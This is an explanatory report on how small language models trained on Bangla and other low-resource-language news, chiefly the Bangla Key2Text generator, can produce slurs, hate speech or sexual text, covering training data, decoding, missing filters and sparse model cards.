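# Harmful output from text generators trained on news in low-resource languages

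## What are these text generators, and what safeguard do they lack?

A text generator is a language model used to write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, the software around it picks one, and the cycle repeats until the text ends. Large companies build the best-known generators, which handle dozens of languages, while university groups and hobbyists build many small ones for a single language. For Bangla, Sinhala or Tagalog, these smaller groups often train on newspaper articles, because news is the largest supply of edited writing online in those languages. They then upload the model for anyone to download, and many of these uploads include nothing to detect or block abusive slang, hate speech or sexual content.

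Talukder and Shahariar (2026) describe one such generator in *Bangla Key2Text*. It turns a handful of Bangla keywords into a sentence, and they state that it has no protection of this kind. Few developers of comparable models are this open about it, so this generator is a good case to follow from the newspaper archive to the download page.

### Languages, base models and decoding

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, labelled data or software, however many people speak it. Bangla is one, although it has more than 300 million native speakers (Bhattacharjee, Hasan and colleagues, *BanglaNLG and BanglaT5*, 2022). Researchers use the term loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) closely examines 150 papers that use it and finds definitions based on four things: economic and political conditions, the people and devices available, existing data and tools,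 and speakers' influence over what developers build. A lack of labelled data was the most common criterion, at 39.8%. Labelled data is text that people have marked by hand, for instance as hateful or not hateful, and developers need it to build a harm detector. A language can therefore have many newspapers online but still lack the data needed for a safeguard.

Sinhala, one of the main languages of Sri Lanka, is roughly in that position. *NSina*, by Hettiarachchi, Premasiri and colleagues, addresses the shortage of training text with a collection of more than 500,000 news articles. Another Sinhala team had two graphics processors and a few weeks to work. It scraped news sites, books and other online sources because no large, clean collection existed, according to the Sri Lankan news outlet Ada Derana.

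Teams of that size rarely train a model from scratch. They take a base model, a general model that someone else has already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller, specific dataset.

The models themselves come in two common designs. An encoder-decoder model has an encoder, which reads the whole input and turns it into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which writes the output while consulting them. That suits jobs with a distinct input and output, such as translation. A decoder-only model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, has just the writing half and continues whatever text it receives. The arithmetic is the same in both. If x is the input and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the output, the model's probability for the whole output is

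P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

and fine-tuning adjusts the model so that the sentences in the dataset get a high P. Nothing in the formula separates a decent sentence from a vile one. If a training sentence contains a slur, training makes the slur more probable in that position.

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into words. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token. Beam search extends several partial sentences at once and returns the one with the best overall score. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. A temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be drawn. The choice of method can affect how often harmful text appears, because greedy decoding will almost never pick a token with a probability of one in two hundred,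 while plain sampling will pick it about once in two hundred draws.

### Slang, hate speech, sexual content and toxicity

Talukder and Shahariar list "slang, hate speech, or adult text" as content their models cannot detect. To linguists, slang is just informal vocabulary, and most of it is harmless, such as "dough" for money. Here the word almost certainly means swearing and vulgar insults, of which "you blithering idiot" is a mild example.

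Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion, ethnicity, caste or sex. It can use only polite words, as in "People of that faith have no business living on our street." Sexual content, such as a detailed account of a couple's wedding night, need not attack anybody. A crude filter for sexual content will probably also remove a health leaflet.

Toxicity is a software term for rude, insulting or threatening language, as scored by a classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes. Scores usually run from 0 to 1. "Shut up, you fool" should score high, though it is not hate speech. The sentence about the street is hate speech but may well score low. "Harmful content" is the umbrella term for abusive slang, hate speech and sexual content.

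Newspapers add the complication of quoted harm, meaning harmful words that a text reports or condemns without endorsing them. "The minister apologised for calling the strikers dogs" contains an insult but is legitimate journalism. Code-mixing is another complication. It is the use of two languages in one sentence, often with one of them written in the other's script. When Talukder and Shahariar entered the English keywords "come" and "police", one of their models wrote a Bangla sentence saying that the police will come, with "police" still in Latin letters. An insult could appear the same way, and a list of bad words in Bangla script would not match it.

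### From newspaper archive to generator

Talukder and Shahariar took their text from *Bangla Newspaper Dataset* (Al Nazi, 2020), a collection of about 409,500 articles in more than 25 categories from the online archive of Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi daily. The dataset includes the number of reader comments on each article but not the comments themselves, so the text is the newspaper's own. Talukder and Shahariar randomly sampled 2.6 million short texts from these articles, averaging about two sentences and 15 words each. They removed special characters and HTML tags, the formatting codes of web pages, but do not describe any check of the content.

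Each text then needed its keywords. Doing that by hand 2.6 million times was out of the question, so they automated it with BanglaBERT, a Bangla model that reads text and does not write it. BanglaBERT turns every word into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers that reflects how the word is used in its context. The extractor takes the average m of all the vectors in the text and scores each word vector w by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly the two point in the same direction:

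score(w) = (w · m) / (|w| |m|)

The extractor keeps the words closest to the average because these are thought to carry the topic. It keeps the top 60% of words from texts of ten words or more, 70% from texts of five to nine words, and 80% from shorter texts. An average text yields 9.4 keywords out of 15 words, so the generator has to put them in order and supply the missing two-fifths. The choice of BanglaBERT over YAKE, a purely statistical method, was close. On 10,000 texts with hand-picked keywords, BanglaBERT scored 33.59% on mean reciprocal rank, a measure of how early the first correct keyword appears, while YAKE scored 33.55%. YAKE did clearly better on one of the other two measures.

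That left 2.6 million pairs of keywords and text: 2 million for training, 500,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Talukder and Shahariar fine-tuned two encoder-decoder models on the training pairs, with two passes over the data. BanglaT5 has 247 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and had already been trained on 27.5 gigabytes of Bangla web text. mT5 is a multilingual model with about 600 million parameters. They started from the version on Hugging Face's *mT5-multilingual-XLSum* page, which its developers had fine-tuned on *XL-Sum*, a set of a million BBC articles with summaries in 44 languages. This version had therefore been trained on a lot of news before it was fine-tuned on Prothom Alo. Each model needed only one consumer graphics card of the kind sold for gaming, so a determined hobbyist could repeat the work.

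One example from the test data has the keywords "boy", "Dhaka", "comes" and "village". The original sentence, in translation, is "The simple village boy comes to Dhaka." The fine-tuned mT5 generated "The boy comes to Dhaka from his village home." BanglaT5 generated "The village boy does not come to Dhaka", which is grammatical and uses all four keywords but means the opposite of the original.

### What the tests measured

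Talukder and Shahariar presented the work in May 2026 at LREC, a conference on language resources. As is typical there, the evaluation relies mostly on automatic scores that compare each generated text with the newspaper text behind the keywords. BERTScore compares the meanings of the words through their vectors, and both models scored about 91%. ROUGE counts shared words and word sequences. On its simplest version, which counts shared single words, mT5 scored 60.6% and BanglaT5 56.4%. BLEU measures matches over longer runs of words, and with runs of up to four words both models scored only about 5%. Word error rate is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the original text, as a share of the original's length. It was 75% for mT5 and 80% for BanglaT5. These high error rates are compatible with a BERTScore of 91% because many different sentences are reasonable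 answers to the same keywords.

None of these scores measures harm, and they can even reward it, because all of them use the newspaper text as the gold standard. If the original contains a slur, a model that reproduces it scores higher on ROUGE and BLEU, while omitting it counts as a word error.

On the 10,000-text subset, BanglaT5 did best with beam search, with a single-word ROUGE score of 61.9%, and Talukder and Shahariar report that they therefore used beam search for the full test set. But the full-set score of 56.36% is almost exactly what BanglaT5 got with top-p sampling on the subset, 56.34%, and the other scores match in the same way. Perhaps the full run used the wrong setting, or somebody copied the wrong column. The discrepancy changes the text-quality scores by a few points, but anyone estimating how often the model produces bad words would need to know which explanation is right.

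Three native speakers also each read both models' outputs for 1,000 test items and marked them as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant to the keywords. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87 for mT5 and 0.84 for BanglaT5, where 1 means perfect agreement. But kappa measures only agreement, and Talukder and Shahariar do not report what share of the outputs the judges found relevant. Nor did they ask the judges whether any outputs were offensive. Asking this about the 2,000 outputs would have produced a rough estimate of the harm rate.

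A last set of tests compared the two fine-tuned models with eight open models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The open models were compressed to 4 bits per parameter and had no training or examples for the task. The best of them reached 12% on single-word ROUGE, against 61.9% for BanglaT5. This is decent evidence that a small specialised model beats a compressed general one that has had no preparation. The comparison left out the far larger frontier models of 2026, so it has no bearing on them, and it did not test the safety of any model.

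### The gap, as its developers describe it

In one sentence of their limitations section, Talukder and Shahariar write that the models "lack mechanisms to detect or filter harmful content", which they call an ethical and safety concern. They report no harmful output and no measurement of how often the models produce it, so the paper gives evidence of a missing safeguard but does not establish whether the models often write something harmful.

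In the ethics section that directly follows, the authors write that the articles were public, that they consider their use of them fair, that the data contain no private information, and that the models are for academic, non-commercial research. They do not mention harmful output.

Most people who use the model will probably never open the paper. They will find the model on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, where each model can have a model card, a page that describes it and explains how to use it. The card for Bangla Key2Text contains installation commands, sample code and one example, in which the model turns the keywords for "how", "dataset", "time", "brother" and "make" into a question asking a brother how long it takes to make a dataset. The card has no section on limitations and no warning about slang, hate speech or adult text.

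### Four places for a safeguard

A developer could add a safeguard to a system like this at four points, the earliest of which is the training data. A data filter is a rule or model that removes text before training. The simplest kind uses a blocklist, removing any text that contains a word or web address on the list. For Key2Text, such a filter would have checked the 2.6 million short texts before anyone extracted keywords from them.

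Developers can also add a safeguard during training, for example by teaching the model to prefer an acceptable sentence over an offensive one when both fit the keywords. The remaining two safeguards operate after release. An input check examines the keywords before they reach the model, and an output check examines the finished sentence before it reaches the user. Either can use a detector, a classifier that labels a text as harmful or not. A detector that checks another model's inputs or outputs is called a guard model, and it is usually a language model itself.

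Key2Text has no safeguard at any of the four points, though it does benefit from some care taken earlier. Newspaper editors had already reviewed the articles, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues considered the risk of offensive text when they chose the sources for BanglaT5.

Checking only the input would not do much for a generator whose purpose is to add words. Talukder and Shahariar tried a list of thirteen keywords that included "teacher", "student", "driver", "motorcycle" and "bus". Given this list, mT5 wrote that several teachers had set fire to a bus and a motorcycle, and BanglaT5 wrote about the recovery of a student's body. Neither is harmful content in the sense used here, since both are ordinary crime reporting, though invented. But the keywords mentioned neither arson nor a corpse, so an input check could not have predicted either output.

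Filters and detectors miss some harmful texts and flag some harmless ones, and three numbers measure these errors. In a made-up example, a generator writes 1,000 sentences, 20 of them harmful, and a detector flags 30 sentences, 15 of them harmful. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the detector catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, 15 of 30, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, 15 of 980, or about 1.5%. Half the alarms are false despite the low false positive rate. This will happen with almost any detector when harmful texts are rare, as one hopes they are in the output of a model trained on news.

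### What other model cards contain

The cards of similar models often have no warning about harmful output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn in their paper that small amounts of offensive text may remain in the training data of BanglaT5, a base model, and they advise using it "with caution, especially for real-world deployment". Its Hugging Face card does not repeat the warning, and the same page lists 57 models that other people have fine-tuned from BanglaT5. The card for the mT5 version that Key2Text started from also has no warning about harmful output.

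Other Bangla generators are no better documented. One GPT-2 model on Hugging Face was trained on 250 megabytes of Prothom Alo, and its card consists of a code sample and a few settings. BanglaGPT, whose card is on Hugging Face's *text_generation_bangla_model* page, was trained on Prothom Alo and a second newspaper, Kaler Kantho, but about half of its 26 gigabytes of training data came from OSCAR, a collection of text from the open web. The card lists the size of each source but contains nothing on harmful output. A third card, on Hugging Face's *GPT2 base model for Bangla* page, describes "extensive preprocessing to ensure quality and consistency" of a 32-gigabyte corpus, which might include a filter for abuse, but readers have no way to tell.

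The situation is similar in languages other than Bangla. The card for the *Hungarian GPT-2 news generator* on Hugging Face lists three news sites as sources and gives the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, but includes no warning. A Sinhala model on Hugging Face, fine-tuned on about 12 megabytes of newswire, has a card of a few lines that also gives a perplexity figure and no warning.

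The card on Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Tagalog* page is the best of the group. Its developers trained the model on Wikipedia and on articles from mainstream Philippine news outlets, and they include a section on limitations and bias. They caution that the output may read like real news but is not, admit that they did not study bias thoroughly, and recommend keeping the model out of any system that interacts with people until someone has done so. They do not mention slang, hate speech or sexual text, but this may not matter much, because a user who took their advice would not let the public use the model. On the *GPT-2* page for the original English model, Hugging Face staff wrote part of the card to complete what the developers had supplied, but small models in Sinhala are unlikely to get that kind of attention.

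These few cards are not a random sample, but two large studies agree with them. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 32,111 model cards from 2022 and found a section on training in 74.3% of them and a section on limitations in 17.4%. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 models on the same site. It found documented technical limitations for 16.7% of them and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%. The two studies counted in different ways, so their figures do not establish a trend, but there is no sign of a great improvement.

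Fine-tuning seems to make documentation thinner. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees through 1.86 million models and found that model cards tend to get shorter from a parent model to its fine-tuned descendants, and that more of their text comes from templates. BanglaT5 shows a similar loss at an earlier stage, since the warning in its paper was left out of its own model card, before it had any descendants.

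A longer card on the base model would not have been enough, however. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) contains a template for a "safety card". Under this template, safety properties hold only for the release that its developers tested, and anyone who fine-tunes the model has to evaluate it again. Key2Text would therefore need its own test for harmful output even if BanglaT5 had passed one.

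## How does harmful language get into news text and the data beneath it?

A generator like Key2Text can pick up harmful language from either of the two collections of text it learns from. Other developers first train the base model on a large collection, mostly from the web. The generator's own developers then fine-tune it on a far smaller newspaper archive.

### What a newspaper prints

Editors keep most abuse out of newspapers, but some of it is newsworthy. A court reporter may repeat the threat for which a man is on trial, a report of a rape has to describe a sexual crime, and a reporter who covers a rally will quote a widely discussed insult. These reports contain quoted harm, but an opinion column can itself be hate speech, for example if the columnist writes that a religious minority is loyal to a foreign power and should leave. Tabloids also use slang. Reader comments and advertisements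 appear on the same web page as the article without passing an editor, and a scraper that doesn't filter them out collects them too.

Grave subjects mostly appear in harmless form, though. One of the samples that Talukder and Shahariar print from their dataset pairs the keywords "student", "statement", "not" and "abused" with the sentence "Even the abused student did not give any statement." The sentence mentions abuse but contains nothing objectionable. Counting texts that mention abuse would therefore be a poor way to estimate how much text is abusive.

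### Counts from the printed press

Some of the most detailed counts of hate speech in newspapers come from Turkey, though Turkish is only a rough stand-in for Bangla because it has more digital text. The Hrant Dink Foundation's *Hate Speech and Discriminatory Discourse in Media 2019* is part of a project that has searched Turkish print media since 2009 for attacks on ethnic, national and religious groups. *Media in Turkey*, an article on the Turkish news site bianet, reports the foundation's totals for 2019. That year, 4,364 articles targeted such groups, with 5,515 items of hate speech against 80 groups. Armenians were the most frequent target.

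Converting these totals into a rate requires the number of articles checked, which is hard to determine because of how the foundation searched. According to the Armenian broadcaster Armradio, for a report on late 2012 the foundation's staff read 16 newspapers by hand and searched the rest of about 1,000 by keyword. If they worked the same way in 2019 and each newspaper ran 50 articles a day (an invented figure), 4,364 articles would be about 1.5% of the output of 16 newspapers but only 0.02% of the output of 1,000. The keyword search will also have missed some hate speech, so even the lower figure is uncertain.

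Adding local newspapers to national ones would give a developer more text, but the Turkish evidence gives no reason to expect the local text to be cleaner. In bianet's *Hate Speech in Print Media in Turkey* (2024), half of the articles with hate speech came from the national press and half from the local press. Bianet gives the period covered as November 2023 to March 2024. Işık, Korkmaz and colleagues (2024), who compiled a hate speech dataset from Turkish news articles, argue that existing detection models often neglect language aimed at particular groups, which is common in news. A search for swear words would probably miss much of this language.

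Other researchers expect very little hate speech in news. *Partisan US News Media Representations of Syrian Refugees* (2022), a study of English-language news sites, uses a classifier to look for offensive speech but not hate speech, on the grounds that the latter "is minimal on online news sites, across ideological leanings". This is an assumption rather than a measurement, but it seems reasonable for edited news. The Turkish totals do not contradict it, since a few thousand articles may be a tiny share of a year's newspapers.

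No comparable rate seems to exist for newspapers in Bangla, Sinhala or Tagalog. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) calls research articles on such languages "quite sparse", and the existing work is mostly about social media.

### Reader comments

Comment sections probably contain much more harmful language than the articles above them. *A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists a set of 1,528 English comments from Fox News, 28% of them hateful. That figure needs care because such shares depend heavily on how each team chose and labelled its texts. In the same table, only 11% of a sample from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum, is hateful, though its members are presumably at least as hateful as Fox News readers.

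*K-HATERS* (2023) applies a classifier to 191,663 Korean comments on society, world and politics news from the summer of 2021, and to the same number on entertainment news. Hateful and offensive comments were less common on entertainment news than on the other sections. Hate speech mainly targeted political groups in the politics section and religious groups in the world section, while offensive comments on entertainment news tended to target individuals such as celebrities. The entertainment comments came from a separate collection, so part of the difference may be due to different dates.

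Key2Text seems to avoid this problem because its source dataset leaves out the comments. The only remaining doubt comes from the ethics statement, where Talukder and Shahariar mention "online text sources" alongside news articles, although their account of the data collection names only the newspaper dataset.

### Losing the speaker

Newspapers can acceptably quote harmful language because the reader can see who said it. For example, an article might read: "The minister addressed party workers on Tuesday. 'The strikers are dogs. They should be chained up.' He apologised the next morning." If somebody cuts this article into two-sentence texts, and a cut falls after the first sentence, one of the texts will be "The strikers are dogs. They should be chained up", with no mention of the minister or his apology. A model trained on this text learns the insult as an ordinary statement, not as something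 a minister was reported to have said.

The texts in Key2Text average 15 words, which is short enough for this to happen often, and there are roughly six of them for every article. They range from one sentence to 67. Talukder and Shahariar do not explain where they cut the articles.

Their own examples show the effect on harmless material. The sentence about the abused student begins with "even", which must refer to other people who kept silent, but the text doesn't mention them. Another sample, "Where did they get these fake news?", reads like a quotation or a line from an opinion piece, and the reader can't tell who asked it.

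Quotation marks would help a little, but it is unclear whether they survived. Talukder and Shahariar removed "special characters" without listing them. Question marks remain in the samples, and mT5 once put a name in single quotation marks, a habit it could also have picked up in earlier training. Other scraps of attribution did get through. Among the five most frequent keywords are "source", "representative" and "AFP", the French news agency, which probably come from bylines and credit lines. (The reported counts, at most 272 among 24 million keywords, are far too low for the whole dataset and may come from a sample.)

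### The web text beneath BanglaT5

BanglaT5 was trained on the same corpus as BanglaBERT, the model that picks the keywords in Key2Text. In *BanglaBERT*, Bhattacharjee, Hasan and colleagues (2021) say they had to collect this corpus themselves. Bangla Wikipedia was only 650 megabytes, and two much larger collections of Bangla web text, OSCAR and CCNet, "contained many offensive texts" that the team said they could not feasibly clean thoroughly. They don't report how many.

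They chose 110 websites instead, going by traffic rankings and by inspecting each site for the volume and quality of its text. The crawl produced about 35 gigabytes. Removing duplicates, non-text content and pages in other languages left 27.5 gigabytes. The published list breaks down as follows:

| Type of site | Number |
|---|---|
| News | 58 |
| Blogs | 18 |
| E-books and stories | 9 |
| Social media and forums | 6 |
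| Encyclopedias | 3 |
| Miscellaneous | 16 |

Prothom Alo is on the list, so BanglaT5 was probably trained on some of the Key2Text articles before fine-tuning. The six social sites include a cricket forum and several technical help sites, which are likely to be milder than a political forum. The blogs may matter more, since there are three times as many of them as social sites.

The two papers on this corpus describe its cleaning differently. In the later one, on BanglaT5, Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that the corpus "had been carefully filtered for offensive or unwanted texts" and that it leaves out colloquial sources to avoid toxic conversations. But the BanglaBERT paper describes no filter for offensive text, only the choice of sites where such text "would be nominal", and its list of sites includes forums. The protection therefore seems to consist of choosing decent websites. Bhattacharjee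 and colleagues admit in both papers that some objectionable text may remain.

### The web text beneath mT5

The other Key2Text model, mT5, started from a much rougher collection called mC4, drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Xue, Constant and colleagues (*mT5*, 2020) took all 71 monthly scrapes then available and kept only pages with at least three lines of 200 characters or more. They removed duplicate lines, as well as any page containing "bad words". They also dropped pages whose language a detection program identified with less than 70% confidence. The threshold for C4, mC4's English predecessor, had been 99%.

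The bad-words rule also comes from C4. As described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), it removes any page containing a word on a public list of obscenities. When they describe the filter, Xue and colleagues do not say which of mC4's 101 languages the list covers. If the list had no Bangla words, a page of Bangla abuse would have passed the filter.

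Bhattacharjee and colleagues considered training BanglaT5 on mC4 but decided against it. They write that mC4 and CCNet contain a lot of noise and offensive text that is hard to remove, and that even small amounts could be dangerous in a generative model. Talukder and Shahariar fine-tuned BanglaT5, but they also fine-tuned a version of mT5, which had learned from mC4, to make Key2Text. That version had been further trained on BBC summaries and comes from the BanglaT5 group's Hugging Face account.

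### What an audit of the web text found

The best evidence on these collections is *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021). Fifty-one volunteers read samples of about 100 lines for each language in five large multilingual datasets, 205 samples in all. They marked lines that were in the wrong language or were not language at all, and flagged offensive or pornographic content. The datasets were mC4, OSCAR and three sets of translated sentence pairs: CCAligned, from Common Crawl; ParaCrawl, from selected websites; and WikiMatrix, from Wikipedia. The first four columns of figures below give every language equal weight, and the last weights languages by size.

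| Dataset | Wrong language | Not language | Offensive | Pornographic | Pornographic, by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mC4 | 15.98% | 11.40% | 0.06% | 0.36% | 0.08% |
| OSCAR | 6.26% | 6.54% | 0.14% | 0.48% | 1.63% |
| CCAligned | 9.44% | 31.42% | 0.01% | 5.30% | 2.86% |
| ParaCrawl | 3.43% | 1.13% | 0.00% | 0.63% | 0.33% |
| WikiMatrix | 6.08% | 1.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Some languages had much worse samples than the averages suggest. In CCAligned, 24% of the Oromo sample was pornographic, as was 18% of the Wolof sample and 14% of the Nepali one. (The paper's text gives the number of languages above 10% as 11, but its table shows nine.) In mC4, 58% of the Shona sample was in the wrong language, much of it Kinyarwanda, and so was half of the Marathi sample. Mislabelling matters for safety because a list of Marathi insults won't catch insults in another language.

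The 16% and 11% for mC4 are averages in which Shona counts as much as English. Weighted by size, the shares fall to 2.3% and 5.0%, and in the Italian sample they were 1% and 7%. But *IT5* (2022), which describes an Italian model, cites the averages as shares of a random sample and gives them as a reason for cleaning the Italian portion again.

The Bangla portion of mC4 was fairly clean. Of 100 lines sampled, 93 were acceptable Bangla, three were in another language, four were not language, and none was pornographic. But if 3% of the Bangla portion were pornographic, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in 20. The low figures for offensive text are even less reliable, because some volunteers did not know the language and used dictionaries and web searches, which may be enough to recognise pornographic spam but probably not an ethnic insult.

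This may explain why the audit's findings are so much milder than the complaints from BanglaBERT's developers, who read the language. The two are also compatible, because an offensive share of 0.14% would mean nearly 12 million offensive sentences among OSCAR's 8.4 billion. The generator BanglaGPT took about half of its training text from OSCAR. OSCAR's creators removed duplicates and sorted lines by language but, as Kreutzer and colleagues note, applied no other filter.

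What little bad text there is in a small language also gets extra weight in mT5. To stop English from swamping everything, Xue and colleagues drew training examples from each language L with probability

p(L) ∝ |L|^0.3

where |L| is the number of examples in that language. The audit lists about 3.1 billion items for English in mC4 and 7.4 million for Bangla, a ratio of roughly 414 to 1. Raised to the power 0.3, the ratio shrinks to about 6 to 1. An individual Bangla page therefore turned up in training about 68 times as often as an individual English page, whether it was a recipe or a rant.

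### The likely rate in edited news

The same audit supports the view that edited text is cleaner. The volunteers flagged nothing offensive or pornographic in 1,997 sentence pairs from Wikipedia, and ParaCrawl, which draws on selected websites, had far less pornography than CCAligned. A newspaper archive without comments should be closer to Wikipedia than to the open web, though it will contain more quoted insults than Wikipedia does.

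The share of harmful texts in the Key2Text data is probably low, but nobody has measured it. If one text in 10,000 were harmful, there would still be 200 harmful texts among the 2 million training pairs. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend reading 100 sentences of any dataset before using it. That is enough to find text in the wrong language, but it would miss harm this rare 99 times out of 100. Somebody would have to read about 30,000 texts for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful example. Talukder and Shahariar had two annotators go through 10,000 texts from the test set, but only to pick out keywords.

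## Why does a model trained mostly on clean news still write harmful text?

If one training text in 10,000 is harmful, about one output in 10,000 will be harmful on average, for inputs like those in the training data. But for some of the keywords people type, the rate can be thousands of times higher.

### What training rewards

Fine-tuning makes the training sentences more probable by minimising the loss, which is the negative logarithm of each sentence's probability, added up over all training pairs. Since that probability is a product over tokens, the loss for one pair is a sum:

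L = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, because log 1 = 0, and adds a lot if that probability was close to 0.

To see what a model with the lowest possible loss would do, take a single context c, meaning an input together with the words written so far. Suppose c occurs n times in the training data, and token a comes next in n_a of those cases. If the model gives a the probability q(a), these cases contribute

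L(c) = −Σ n_a log q(a)

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the model can raise one only by lowering another. Moving a sliver of probability from token b to token a lowers the loss by n_a/q(a) per unit moved and raises it by n_b/q(b). At the minimum these two amounts are equal for every pair of tokens, so q(a) has to be proportional to n_a:

q(a) = n_a / n

The ideal model therefore gives each word a probability equal to how often it follows the same context in the training data, whether or not the word is harmful. If a slur follows a certain phrase three times out of ten, it should get a probability of 30% after that phrase, and so should the word "Tuesday" if it follows equally often.

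### A keyword with a bad record

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the name of a small religious sect is a keyword in 50 of the 2 million training pairs. The sect is mostly in the news when somebody insults it, so 20 of the 50 texts are abusive. If every other text is clean, the overall rate of abuse is 0.001%. But given only the sect's name, a model that matched the training data perfectly would write abuse 40% of the time.

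A model less likely to produce abuse would have a higher training loss. If we treat the choice between an abusive and a harmless text as a single step and use natural logarithms, the total loss on the 50 texts is 33.7 for a model that gives abuse a probability of 40%, and 92.4 for one that gives it 1%.

A real model will only approximate this, because it has just fifty examples and will also generalise from the names of other groups, which could raise or lower the figure. Most inputs also contain several keywords. Adding "festival" to the sect's name might bring the rate close to zero, while adding "traitor" might bring it close to 100%. However, Talukder and Shahariar also tried single keywords and got very short but complete texts, so a user could enter only the sect's name.

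A random check of the outputs would probably miss the problem. The name occurs in one pair out of 40,000, so a sample of 1,000 test items, as many as the human judges read, has about a 1 in 40 chance of including it.

### How decoding changes the odds

The 40% is a probability inside the model, and the decoding method determines how often users see the abuse. A temperature T changes each probability to

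q_T(a) = q(a)^(1/T) / Σ q(b)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens b. At a temperature of 0.5 this means squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, so 40/60 becomes 0.16/0.36, or about 31/69. The same setting makes things worse if abuse is already the likelier option. The table assumes that a single token decides between abuse and a harmless sentence.

| Decoding | Abuse starts at 40% | Abuse starts at 60% |
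|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 36% | 64% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 21% | 79% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

A low temperature therefore protects fairly well against stray slurs but poorly against keywords that often appear with slurs in the training data. Top-p sampling has a similar limit. With p at 0.95, the setting Talukder and Shahariar used, a slur with a probability of 0.5% will often fall into the discarded 5%, but one with a probability of 40% will stay.

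Beam search can be worse than either, because it compares the probabilities of whole sentences. Suppose the 20 abusive texts all quote the same insult from one speech, while the 30 harmless texts start with the same word and then all differ. The insult has a probability of 40% and each harmless text has 2%. Greedy decoding picks the first word of the harmless texts, which has a probability of 60%, and then writes something harmless. A beam search that keeps two candidates, as in Key2Text, keeps both openings after the first step. Once the harmless texts diverge, each has a probability of only 2%, so the search always outputs the insult.

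It is hard to know which of these cases applies to the published results. Talukder and Shahariar report that BanglaT5's single-word ROUGE score under greedy decoding was 58.68% at a temperature of 0.3 and 60.96% at 0.7. Temperature never changes which token is most likely, so greedy decoding should give identical text at both settings. The scores at 0.7 nearly match those listed for top-k sampling, which may be what actually ran.

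### When the user supplies the word

A user can also enter a slur as a keyword. In training, every keyword came from the text the model had to write, so the model learned that keywords nearly always belong in the output. It will usually include a slur like any other keyword and write a fluent sentence around it.

A sentence that contains a slur may report it or use it. News text contains both kinds of sentence, and small errors can turn one into the other. BanglaT5 once added a "not" that reversed the meaning of a sentence about a village boy. If it dropped the "not" from "The strikers are not dogs", the sentence would become an insult.

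The models sometimes leave out a keyword, which can accidentally make the text less harmful if the keyword is a slur. Talukder and Shahariar also tested constrained beam search, which removes this accidental protection. Their procedure first generates a text with ordinary beam search, then checks which keywords are missing and generates the text again with those keywords forced in. The second search looks for the most probable sentence that contains the required words, even if that sentence is improbable. It added missing keywords, but the quality of the text fell, and forcing one keyword in often pushed others out.

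### Harmful words from harmless input

Translation models, many of which have the same encoder-decoder design as Key2Text, sometimes produce foul language from a polite sentence. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a translation system for 200 languages, calls this added toxicity. It can come from a mistranslation or from a hallucination, meaning a word with no basis in the input.

Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, had a model from that project translate 472,991 English sentences like "I am a disabled parent" into 164 languages. None of the sentences contained a word from the team's list of toxic English terms, but between 0% and 5% of the translations contained a listed word, depending on the language. In one example, "gangly" became a Catalan word for "bastard". The languages with the most added toxicity tended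 to be low-resource ones, although Indonesian was also among the worst six. The 5% ceiling is partly a product of the method, because the team removed languages above it, reasoning that their word lists must be faulty. They also left out Bangla, Hindi and Sinhala because their way of splitting text into words did not work for these languages.

Costa-jussà and colleagues also estimated how much each output word depended on the input. The average was 37.5% for toxic words and 39.0% for all words. The lower average for toxic words fits the idea that some of them have no basis in the input, but the difference is small, and nearly half of the toxic words they examined depended on the input strongly enough to look like mistranslations.

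A keyword-to-text generator constantly has to add words that have no source in its input, which would be a fault in translation. Key2Text adds about two words for every three it receives, so it probably has more chances than a translation system to add a harmful one. But because it was trained on newspapers, most of its additions should be ordinary.

### Memorised passages

A model can also memorise a passage from its training data and reproduce it word for word. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses a common test for this. Researchers give the model the beginning of a training passage and count the passage as memorised if the model completes it exactly under greedy decoding.

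Ishihara and Takahashi (2024), in *Quantifying Memorization and Detecting Training Data of Pre-trained Language Models*, ran a similar test with a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model that they trained on articles from the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei. They gave the model the free openings of 1,000 of those articles and compared its continuations with the text behind the paywall. The longest exact match was 25 characters after one pass over the data and 48 after 15 passes. For four general Japanese models, the longest matches were 12 to 19 characters.

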